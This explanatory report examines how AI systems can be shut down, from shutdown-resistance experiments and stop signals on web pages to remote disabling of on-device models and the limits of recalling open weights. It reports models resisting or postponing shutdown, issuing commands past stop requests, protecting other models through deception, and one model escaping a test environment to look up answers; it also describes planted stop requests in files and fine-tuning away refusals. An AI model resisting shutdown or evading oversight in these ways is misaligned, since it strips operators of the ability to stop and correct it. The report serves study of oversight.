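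Researchers have tested more systematically whether models let themselves be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the best-known test, a 2025 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next fetch would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

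The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%.

Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They came from a single artificial task on which nothing harmful depended, and one model accounted for most of the resistance that survived clear instructions. Clearer instructions could also remove the behaviour completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, and all of them complied, even when the team explained that it was going to replace them with a more capable system. BlueDot published a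 small replication in which OpenAI's o4-mini first resisted, then complied in all 100 runs once the instructions were unambiguous.

So a drive to survive probably doesn't explain most of the resistance. The models had a task to finish and an unclear order that interfered with it. But someone in Yue's position could still face the same resistance, because people who need to stop an agent in a hurry often give unclear orders while it has a task to finish.

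A newer experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of the objections. It inserted requests to stop into records of half-finished programming work, using 50 tasks from each of two standard tests and 50 recorded sessions of real developers working with an AI assistant. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 runs. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the budget was nearly gone. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's *digital signature*, a code that shows whether the request came from the operator.

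Most models nearly always stopped. On average, 0.8% of responses didn't comply on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% didn't on Terminal-Bench 2, the two standard tests. The rate was 1.4% on the developer sessions, where four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their runs. Rates this low still matter when there are many agents. If 1,200 agents each had a 1.4% chance of ignoring a stop request, about 17 would carry on.

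Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version with no signature to check, using 300 responses per model on each standard test. In a third experiment, they planted false shutdown requests in files and search results that the agent read while working. The correct response was to continue. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
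|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests are unsigned, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey a stranger who hides a request in a spreadsheet. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests but also 23% of the genuine ones, and it obeyed every genuine request once it could check who had sent it. For most models, then, a way to prove who is giving the order has much of the same effect as the instruction to allow shutdown had in Palisade's experiment.

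In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. It treated another order to stop, which mentioned the budget, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the standard tests, most of the agents that failed to comply simply issued their next command without ever refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

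The experiment is also less artificial than Palisade's. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues had two AI judges estimate how likely each conversation was to be a test. With the shutdown request included, the developer sessions scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of real conversations. The two standard tests scored 0.95 and 0.98.

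But the runs measure only what a model does once the request arrives. An agent that tricked its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The user also supplied all the goals, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

Relying on another AI system to stop an agent is risky because that system may protect the agent instead. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other model, and their behaviours included deception and disabling the shutdown. An operator can still use a model to raise the alarm, as OpenAI does, but the stop should work without any model's cooperation.

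### Stopping someone else's agent

The owner of a website that an agent is attacking has fewer options than the agent's operator. The owner can block an account or revoke a credential, as Hugging Face did, but has no access to the agent's program. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies whether a site could stop an agent by displaying text for it to read. The paper's benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 prompts that direct an agent to do something harmful on a test website, such as harass someone or collect personal data. The stopping text always appears on the second page the agent visits.

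The researchers tried four kinds of text: a direct command to halt, a legal warning that cites real laws, a string of characters optimised by computer to trigger refusals, and AutoGuard, a text that an automated search selected for leading models to conclude that their task was illegitimate. To measure side effects, they also showed each text to agents doing 250 harmless tasks. The table gives the share of harmful agents that halted at once, excluding those that refused the task before seeing the text. The figures for harmless tasks come only from GPT-5.2.

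| Text on the page | Harmful agents that halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 79% |
| AutoGuard | 47% | 22% |
| Command to halt | 46% | 1% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 4% | 48% |

The highest halt rate was 98%, for AutoGuard against an agent that ran on Grok 4.3 and could see images of the page. But a malicious operator can instruct the agent to ignore stop signals on web pages. With that instruction in place, AutoGuard halted the agent only 16% of the time and the direct command 8%. These rates are upper limits, because in practice an agent might never open the page that carries the text. Each figure comes from a single round of runs.

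An equally serious side effect is that agents completed almost none of the harmless tasks when the command to halt was on the page. A site that used it would therefore also turn away agents doing legitimate work, such as comparing prices for a customer. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payments, where fewer harmless agents would encounter it.

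This method may also become less effective as agents become more secure. A stop command on a web page reaches the agent the same way as the false requests that Biyani and colleagues planted in files, and developers train models to ignore instructions from such sources. Fable 5 stopped for only one of those 32 planted requests, so a website's operator might have trouble stopping it even with good reason.

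Lee and colleagues regard such text as a stopgap until a shared protocol gives any site an authenticated way to tell any agent what it must not do. For agents on the web, this would come close to a universal off switch, if "universal" means that they share one design. It would work on agents built to honour it, and a signature would let an agent distinguish a site's real order from a planted one. Someone who sends out an agent to steal data would leave the protocol out, so the site would have to block the agent's account or revoke its credentials.

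## Turning off software on millions of devices

A model that runs on a phone or laptop can answer without contacting its vendor, so the vendor can't stop it by refusing requests. The vendor has to get a command to every device or program the software in advance to stop by itself.

Such models are already common. In April 2026, Google (2026) reported that its small language model, Gemini Nano, was available on over 140 million devices. It comes with high-end phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp, according to ケータイ Watch's *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026). Google also installs it with its Chrome browser, as a 4 GB file of weights (9to5Google, 2026). Chrome has over 3.4 billion users, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*, but far fewer people have the model, because many computers are too weak to run it or lack the roughly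 20 GB of free space needed to download it.

*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) describes how macOS 27, Apple's latest Mac software, puts a language model on every Mac that can run the company's AI features. The larger of Apple's two on-device models has 20 billion *parameters*, the numbers that make up the weights. Samsung told AAP that more than 400 million of its Galaxy devices had AI features at the end of 2025, and that it wanted 800 million by the end of 2026. Samsung may be counting features that run on servers.

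Some products, such as Apple's Siri, send some questions to a model on the device and others to models in the cloud. Users never see which one answers, according to TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*. Apple could turn off the cloud models as Anthropic turned off Fable 5, but the model on the phone would keep working. On Android, the features that use Gemini Nano work even in airplane mode.

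### Four ways to disable a program remotely

| Method | What travels to the device | What the device must do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote setting | A small value, such as "feature off" | Fetch the value and check it before running the feature | The device is offline, the program has no such check, or the owner removes it |
| Pushed update | New software, sometimes several gigabytes | Download it, install it and often restart | The device is offline or full, or the owner refuses or undoes updates |
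| Certificate revocation | Notice that the vendor's signature is no longer valid | Check the signature and refuse to open the program | The device is offline, the program is already open, or the owner overrides the block |
| Expiring licence | A renewal with a new end date | Stop if the date passes without a renewal | The owner removes the check or sets back the clock |

A remote setting is the quickest to send because the software that reads it is already on the device. Microsoft's Known Issue Rollback uses one to undo faulty changes to Windows. When Microsoft's programmers fix a bug, they leave the old code beside the new, and Windows runs one or the other depending on a setting. If the fix causes trouble, Microsoft changes the setting in its cloud, and each connected PC returns to the old code at its next restart (Vernon, 2021, *Known Issue Rollback*). Microsoft doesn't use this method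 for security fixes, because the old code may contain the hole that the fix closed.

Microsoft can't change the setting directly on every PC. On computers that a company manages, the company's administrator has to download and apply the rollback. Microsoft also warns that a device that doesn't connect to its update service won't get the rollback.

A pushed update can do more than a remote setting, because it replaces the software. In 2016, Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone after batteries caught fire. By early November, customers had returned about 85% of the phones, and Weiss (2016) reported that the company was sending the rest an update that limited charging to 60% of capacity. A month later, about 133,000 phones in the United States had still not been returned, according to Kastrenakes (2016). Samsung then announced a final update, starting on 19 December, that would stop the phones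 from charging or working as mobile devices.

Samsung needed the phone networks to deliver this update, and Verizon at first refused. *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2016) reported that the company changed its mind on 15 December, four days before the rollout began. The rollout could then take up to 30 days. Even with a known fire hazard and a single manufacturer, delivering the stop command took weeks and required the agreement of companies that hadn't made the phone.

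Revoking a certificate works through the operating system. A vendor signs its programs with a secret key, and a *signing certificate* confirms whose key it is. Someone who steals the key can pass off their own software as the vendor's, so the vendor or the maker of the operating system can revoke the certificate. Devices that learn of the revocation refuse to open programs that carry the old signature. A Mac may learn of it by asking Apple's servers. It also has a background task that checks for revocations. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020) found that this task was initially set to run every three days.

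In spring 2026, OpenAI revoked the certificate it used to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. On 31 March, an OpenAI system with access to the certificate had run a malicious version of Axios, a programming library. OpenAI thought the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate but decided to revoke it anyway. It explained in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that from 8 May, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificate.

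OpenAI waited a month to revoke the certificate because doing so immediately would have disrupted people who hadn't updated yet. It could wait because Apple was already blocking new software signed with the old certificate by default. In May, a second attack exposed more of its certificates, and OpenAI again delayed revocation, until 12 June, AppleInsider reports. A certificate usually covers both good and bad versions of a program, so revoking it is a clumsy way to stop one faulty AI feature. Revocation also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's models, because they run on remote servers.

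Revoking an app's certificate doesn't always have the same effect on installed copies. Apple's *Certificates* says that if Apple revokes the certificate for a Mac app sold outside its store, users can no longer install the app. If it revokes the certificate for an iPhone app that a company made for its own staff, the app stops running. But *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer’s Apps* (2020) recounts that after Apple revoked a developer's certificates in 2020, a user found that a Mac app they already had would no longer launch. A vendor that plans to use revocation as an off switch therefore needs to test it on each type of device.

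With an expiring licence, the vendor doesn't need to reach the device to turn the software off. The vendor regularly gives each device permission to run the software for, say, another seven days, and can turn it off by no longer sending renewals. Some proposals for AI chips rely on the same idea.

All four methods assume that the owner hasn't altered the software. Mondaq points out that a switch on a local device works only if the device can be reached from outside and the owner hasn't broken the manufacturer's restrictions. Once someone has removed the checks from a program, its vendor has no more control over it than over a model that anyone can download.

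### How many devices keep running

Suppose a vendor changes a remote setting to turn off an AI feature on 10 million devices. Of these, 2% never connect. The others connect at random, once a day on average, so on any given day some connect three times and others not at all. The chance that one of them still hasn't connected after t days is e^(−t), where e is about 2.718. If the feature stops as soon as a device connects, then

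share still running = 0.02 + 0.98e^(−t)

Half the devices stop within about 17 hours, but 3.8 million are still running after a day and 690,000 after three. After a week 210,000 are left, and waiting longer would stop only about 9,000 of them, because the rest will never connect.

Microsoft's figures allow a rough check of the formula. In April 2020, a Windows update stopped some games from running. Microsoft noticed complaints on 27 April and had found the cause by 29 April. It decided on a rollback at 7:40 that evening and began sending it by 10 p.m. The rollback had reached 145 million PCs by 6 p.m. the next day, about 20 hours later, and 236 million after 72 hours. The 20-hour total was 61% of the 72-hour total, close to the 60% expected if PCs connected at random, once a day on average.

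The match is encouraging, but it doesn't test the assumption that 2% of devices never connect, because Vernon counts only PCs that received the setting. Those PCs also had to restart before the setting took effect. Microsoft now states that consumer devices install a rollback within 24 hours, but this can be true only of devices that are switched on and connected.

The April rollback also shows the value of catching a fault early. Only about 170,000 PCs had installed the faulty update by 29 April, so nearly all of the 236 million received the new setting before they had the problem. A vendor that releases an AI feature gradually can likewise turn it off on most devices before anyone has used it there.

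How much the last 200,000 devices matter depends on the kind of harm the feature can do. In the first week after the command is sent, the devices that do connect run the feature for a combined total of about 9.8 million days before receiving it. The devices that never connect add only 1.4 million days that week, though they would reach 9.8 million after seven weeks. A device that is fully offline can't be used to attack anyone over the internet. But an owner can block only the vendor's servers, and people who want to misuse the feature have the most reason to do this.

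### Using a licence to reach the rest

An expiring licence turns off the software on these remaining devices. Suppose each device gets a new seven-day licence whenever it connects. If the vendor changes the remote setting and stops renewing licences at the same time, the number of devices still running the software falls as follows.

| Time since the vendor's decision | Running, remote setting only | Running, with a seven-day licence as well |
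|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.8 million | 3.6 million |
| 3 days | 690,000 | 480,000 |
| 7 days | 210,000 | 0 |

The licence makes little difference on the first day, because most devices still running the feature have several days left before their licence expires. After seven days, no unmodified device can still run it. The 200,000 devices that never connect had already lost the feature a week after getting their first licence, even though nothing was wrong with the feature. Some of their owners might be on ships or in hospitals that keep equipment offline for good reason.

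The vendor also has to keep its renewal servers running. If they fail for five days, about 1.3 million of the devices that normally connect will have lost the feature. That number rises to 3.6 million after six days and to all 9.8 million after seven. The length of the licence is therefore the longest that any device can keep the feature after renewals stop, whether the vendor stopped them deliberately or its servers failed.

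A shorter licence also cuts off more devices by accident. If devices connect once a day on average, a one-day licence would leave about 3.6 million of them without the feature at any given moment, because they hadn't connected in the past 24 hours. The number falls to about 490,000 with a three-day licence and about 9,000 with a seven-day licence. To use one-day licences, the vendor would need devices to connect many times a day.

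In January 2026, Logitech's Mac apps stopped launching because the company, which makes mice and keyboards, had forgotten to renew a certificate that parts of the apps used to communicate with each other. Logitech confirmed that an internet connection made no difference. The updater relied on the same certificate, so Logitech couldn't use it to send out a repair, and users had to download a patch by hand, according to *Logitech Certificate Expiration Breaks App* (2026). A licence that expires therefore needs a renewal route that still works after expiry.

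A fault in Apple's systems had a similar effect in November 2020. Macs were checking certificates online, and The Eclectic Light Company reported that many users couldn't launch any apps. A vendor could let software keep running if a check gets no answer, but then anyone could avoid the off switch by blocking the check.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a file to help the software recognise new kinds of attack. The file called for 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mistake because they accepted any value in the 21st place, which meant the software never had to read it.

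CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that only computers online during that time were at risk. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

Repairing the computers took far longer. A computer that kept crashing couldn't stay online long enough to receive the corrected file, so CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers steps to follow on the machine itself. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained that staff had to do this on each computer unless they could automate it. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines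 were back online by the evening of 24 July, California time, and about 99% by 29 July. Getting to 97% took more than 100 times as long as withdrawing the file.

If a vendor's software is in constant contact with its servers, an off command could reach millions of devices in little more than an hour, much faster than in the once-a-day example. A mistaken command would spread just as fast. The vendor can reverse the mistake by sending another command if the device can still connect, but if the first command stops the device from starting, someone may have to visit every machine. An off switch for an AI feature should therefore not stop the program that receives commands.

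The faulty file contained settings and no program code, so a remote setting isn't automatically safer than an update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two changes the company made afterwards. The company now sends such files to a small group of computers first and widens the group in stages, and customers can choose when and where to install them. Both changes are sensible protections against a bad file, but they would slow an emergency stop. A vendor could avoid some of the delay by testing its off command in stages beforehand, so that it can send the command to everyone at once in an emergency.

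### What Google and Apple provide for their own models

Google already deletes its Gemini Nano model from computers without asking. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome may do this when the disk is nearly full, a company's policy disables the feature, or the user hasn't met other conditions for 30 days. Chrome can delete the model mid-session, even while it is answering. For organisations that manage Chrome centrally, Google says changes to AI settings typically take effect in minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone.

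Google's three reasons don't include an emergency recall of the model from all users, although the company could probably carry one out with the same tools. Google would have to stop supplying the download as well as delete the file, because Chrome downloads the model again as soon as a website or other application requests it. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* found that Chrome also downloads the file again if a user deletes it by hand. Google says that this doesn't happen if the user turns the model off in Chrome's settings.

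Google could also replace a harmful model with a safer one. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts, so someone who leaves it open for two weeks could keep the old model that long. Every new version is a complete download because the weights can change too much for a small patch to be practical.

On Android, a system service called AICore runs and updates the Gemini Nano model, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. AICore can keep the old model for up to three days after an update, and 9to5Google reports that this lets the phone switch back immediately if the new one is faulty. Some phones also let the owner remove AICore's updates and return to the version that came with the phone, according to Centrum.cz's *Váš Android může potají držet dvě kopie AI modelu*. Both options help when an update goes wrong, but if Google used an update to remove a dangerous ability,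 the owner could restore it the same way.

Google would also need to prepare more than one replacement, because its phones don't all run the same version of Gemini Nano. Android Authority found that the Pixel 10 phones can run the third version, while the Pixel 9 is limited to the second.

A Mac owner can turn off Apple's AI features and recover about 7 GB of space, as Cuevas describes in *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model*. This off switch works only on the owner's computer. To turn the model off for everyone, Apple would need a remote setting or an update, with the same delays as any other vendor.

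### One large vendor or many small ones

Many Android apps use the copy of Gemini Nano that AICore runs, so Google could disable the AI features in all of them with one change. If each app came with its own model, every vendor would have to act separately.

Suppose one vendor controls 10 million devices and 200 smaller vendors control 50,000 each. Each vendor has a 95% chance of sending out a working off command within a day, and vendors fail independently of one another. The large vendor has a 95% chance of getting the command out to all its devices, while the chance that all 200 small vendors succeed is about 1 in 28,500. About ten of the small vendors will probably fail, which leaves about 500,000 devices without a command.

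Small vendors would probably do worse than 95%. Some have nobody on call at night or never built a setting they can change remotely. Others have gone out of business, and perhaps nobody still has the key to sign an update. Whoever orders the stop also has to find all the vendors. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI is on phones, laptops and networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

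The maker of an operating system can sometimes block an app when its vendor can't or won't. Apple reserves the right to revoke any developer's certificate at its sole discretion, so it could block a small company's Mac app without the company's help. But this wouldn't affect the company's Windows or Android app. When OpenAI revoked its certificate in May, only its Mac apps needed replacing.

Concentrating control in one vendor makes it easier to order a stop, but a mistake can do more damage. The CrowdStrike file didn't affect more than 99% of Windows computers, largely because most of them didn't run CrowdStrike's software. In the example, a faulty command from one small vendor could disable 50,000 devices, while one from the large vendor could disable all 10 million.

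## Models that anyone can download

On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model had run on Moonshot's own servers since 23 October, and during those 12 days the company could have withdrawn it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Moonshot can still close its own service and delete the file from Hugging Face, but every downloaded copy would keep working.

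A downloaded copy is exact, works offline and sends nothing back to the developer, who can't find out how many copies exist or who has them. The owner can also alter it by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new examples. This can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The owner can also leave out any filters the developer applies to its hosted version. O'Brien and colleagues called their deployment corrections "largely unenforceable" for open models.

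Moonshot has already discovered a problem with a model too late to recall it. Scientific American reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its previous model, Kimi K3, by 27 July, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that they arrived as promised. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a closed test environment to look up a test's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A company that only hosted its model could have paused it while investigating.

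### Trying to recall a published model

Hugging Face could remove K3.1 Pro, which would stop new downloads from that site. People who already have the file could still use it, and the licence allows them to pass it on. Other sites could recognise a re-uploaded copy by its *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but changing a single number in the weights changes the hash.

Removal works best in the first hours. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in half a byte. Downloading them would take about 31 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits a second, but less than 20 minutes in a data centre with a connection a hundred times faster.

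A licence can give the developer some control over large hosts, though a criminal would ignore it. Metro Libre reports that a company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could use such agreements to require hosts to stop running the model on request. Other developers ask for much less. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and share the model almost without conditions.

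An expiry date or remote check works well on managed devices but is much harder to build into open weights. Many programs can run the weights, so a user can choose one without the check. A developer could train the model itself to refuse requests after a certain date, but fine-tuning could remove the refusal.

Another idea is to build models that run only on particular hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of this approach as low, the category it uses for methods without a working prototype.

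Pressure on cloud hosts would reach more people, because few can run the largest models themselves. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro needs nearly 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. A company that sells access to the model can refuse requests, as AWS did for Fable 5, but one that only rents out computers may not know which model a customer is running. The remaining option in that case is to control the chips.

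The best available usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. These requests go to models on company servers, so the hosts could cut off access. The figures leave out businesses that run a model on their own machines, and OpenRouter's customers may choose open models more often than other people.

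Download counts do not measure how much a model is used, since one download can serve a thousand employees or sit unused on a disk. Some governments have also built on open models. Singapore's national model uses Alibaba's Qwen, so a recall of Qwen would have to cover altered versions under other names.

Nobody can measure private use of an open model, but a hypothetical example shows how much of the model's use each remedy could affect. Suppose 30% of its use is on the developer's own service, 40% on large commercial hosts, 10% on small hosts and 20% on private computers.

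| Remedy | Share of existing use it could stop | Who could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer closes its own service | 30% | Everyone who uses another copy |
| Removal from download sites | 0% | Everyone who already has access to a copy |
| Licence terms for large hosts | 40% | Small hosts, private users and anyone who breaks the licence |
| Expiry date or remote check | Close to 0% | Anyone who runs the weights in other software |
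| Pressure on all commercial hosts | 50% | Private users, and customers of hosts that refuse |

If every host cooperated, these measures could together stop 80% of use. Some of the people who lost access would set up private copies, and anyone planning a serious crime already has good reason to use one.

### Safeguards before release

A developer can't recall every copy of a model that anyone can download, so its best chance to limit harm comes before release. Moonshot tried to do this with K3.1 Pro after seeing the model get steadily better during training at writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises that the model practised later. The company removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

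Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. For each task, the model received a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run any code the model chose. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Constantin gives the scores and Moonshot's figure for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

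| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The reduction in ability applies to every copy, including those on computers that never go online, which a recall could not reach. But without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general coding skill, because a programmer who can find and fix a flaw knows most of what an attacker needs.

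Someone with enough computing power could also restore what Moonshot removed. K3.1 Pro's licence allows fine-tuning, and Barnett and colleagues also rate methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning as low in readiness. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. K3's weights have been public since the summer, so another laboratory could give K3 similar training and include the security material. An attacker without those resources could download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's cuts will therefore do little to protect the public unless other developers make similar ones.

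Moonshot defends the release of K3.1 Pro by saying that it remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. The company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

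The defensive benefit is real, but comparing open models with hosted ones is a weak safety standard. A hosted model has filters and an off switch, so an open model with the same ability is more dangerous. The standard also loosens whenever hosted models improve. It would allow Moonshot to publish a model next year that is much better at hacking than any hosted model today, as long as a hosted competitor was even better.

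A developer can also keep a dangerous model's weights private and give selected users access through its servers. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to this or to limits on open release. Moonshot could have tested K3.1 Pro on its servers for longer than 12 days, with outside researchers looking for problems while the company could still withdraw the model.

### Copies inside closed networks

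A vendor can also lose the ability to shut off a model when it supplies the model to a customer's closed network. Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model built for national security work. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

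The US government argued in court that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon was crossing the company's "red lines", according to Dawn's *Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military, US govt says*.

In a March court statement for Anthropic, Ramasamy wrote that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic said its staff couldn't log into a military system to change or disable a model, and could supply updates only with the government's approval. At a hearing, the government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without consent, though its audit was still under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. In April,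 Anthropic told an appeals court in Washington that it could neither see how the Pentagon used a deployed model nor shut the model down, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this account. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its technology once that technology is in a national security system. Claude Gov has a monitor that records how risky each prompt looks, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The limits on surveillance and weapons exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

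The appeals court in Washington, which was considering a designation under a different rule, sided with the Pentagon in September by two votes to one. The Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing certain tasks. A company could do this before delivering a model, without a remote switch. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

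In this kind of network, the customer has the off switch. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a corrected version, but the Pentagon would have to stop the faulty one itself. Anthropic at least knows whom to contact, whereas Moonshot doesn't know who has most copies of K3.1 Pro. The Pentagon has an understandable reason to refuse an emergency switch controlled by the vendor, because the vendor could also use it during a war. In June, though, the same government relied on Anthropic's control of its commercial service to get Fable 5 withdrawn.

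### Whether open models make the switch pointless

Critics argue that turning off a hosted model achieves little if people can download one that is nearly as good. An article on the legal-analysis site Lawfare describes open models as already extremely useful for organising cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, and promoted it as a model that customers anywhere could run on their own hardware. They see the release as a response to the withdrawal, though Z.ai must have started building the model earlier. The release gave businesses that had just lost Fable 5 a new alternative.

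Open models come closer to hosted ones on some tasks than on others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the open model K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Open models are further behind at hacking. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 narrow hacking tasks. The two models performed about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was longer on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out an entire attack.

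Defenders of a switch limited to the most capable hosted models reply that a few months can matter a great deal. In December, AISI published results from a cyber range with much stronger protections than its earlier ones. Two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier. Even so, only the newer models succeeded, so an attacker limited to an older or weaker model might fail completely.

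The defenders' case depends on hosted models keeping this lead and on the kind of harm. Breaking into a poorly protected clinic takes a fairly fixed level of skill, and once open models reach it, turning off hosted ones won't prevent the attack. Breaking into a well-defended bank takes more skill than its security team has, and the team can use the strongest hosted models to find and fix flaws before open models catch up. A switch on hosted models protects the bank for longer than the clinic, as long as the bank's security team can still use those models during a stop.

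The critics' argument depends on someone being able to replace a model that has been switched off. A hacker who loses access to Fable 5 can try GLM-5.2 instead. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, there was no outside attacker to continue with another model. OpenAI needed a way to stop those agents, even though people could download other models.

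## Why stopping a machine differs from stopping a text writer

Suppose someone asks a phone app to draft a message declining a dinner invitation. The draft does nothing until the user sends it. If the vendor turns the app off halfway through a sentence, nobody gets hurt, and the user can immediately finish the sentence or delete it.

Turning off a text writer doesn't always end the harm, though. If a user has already posted a false rumour it wrote, other people have read it and may have passed it on. Some users also depend on text writers. Someone who can't type may use one for every message, and a clinic may use one to answer patients. These users need another way to write before the tool is turned off.

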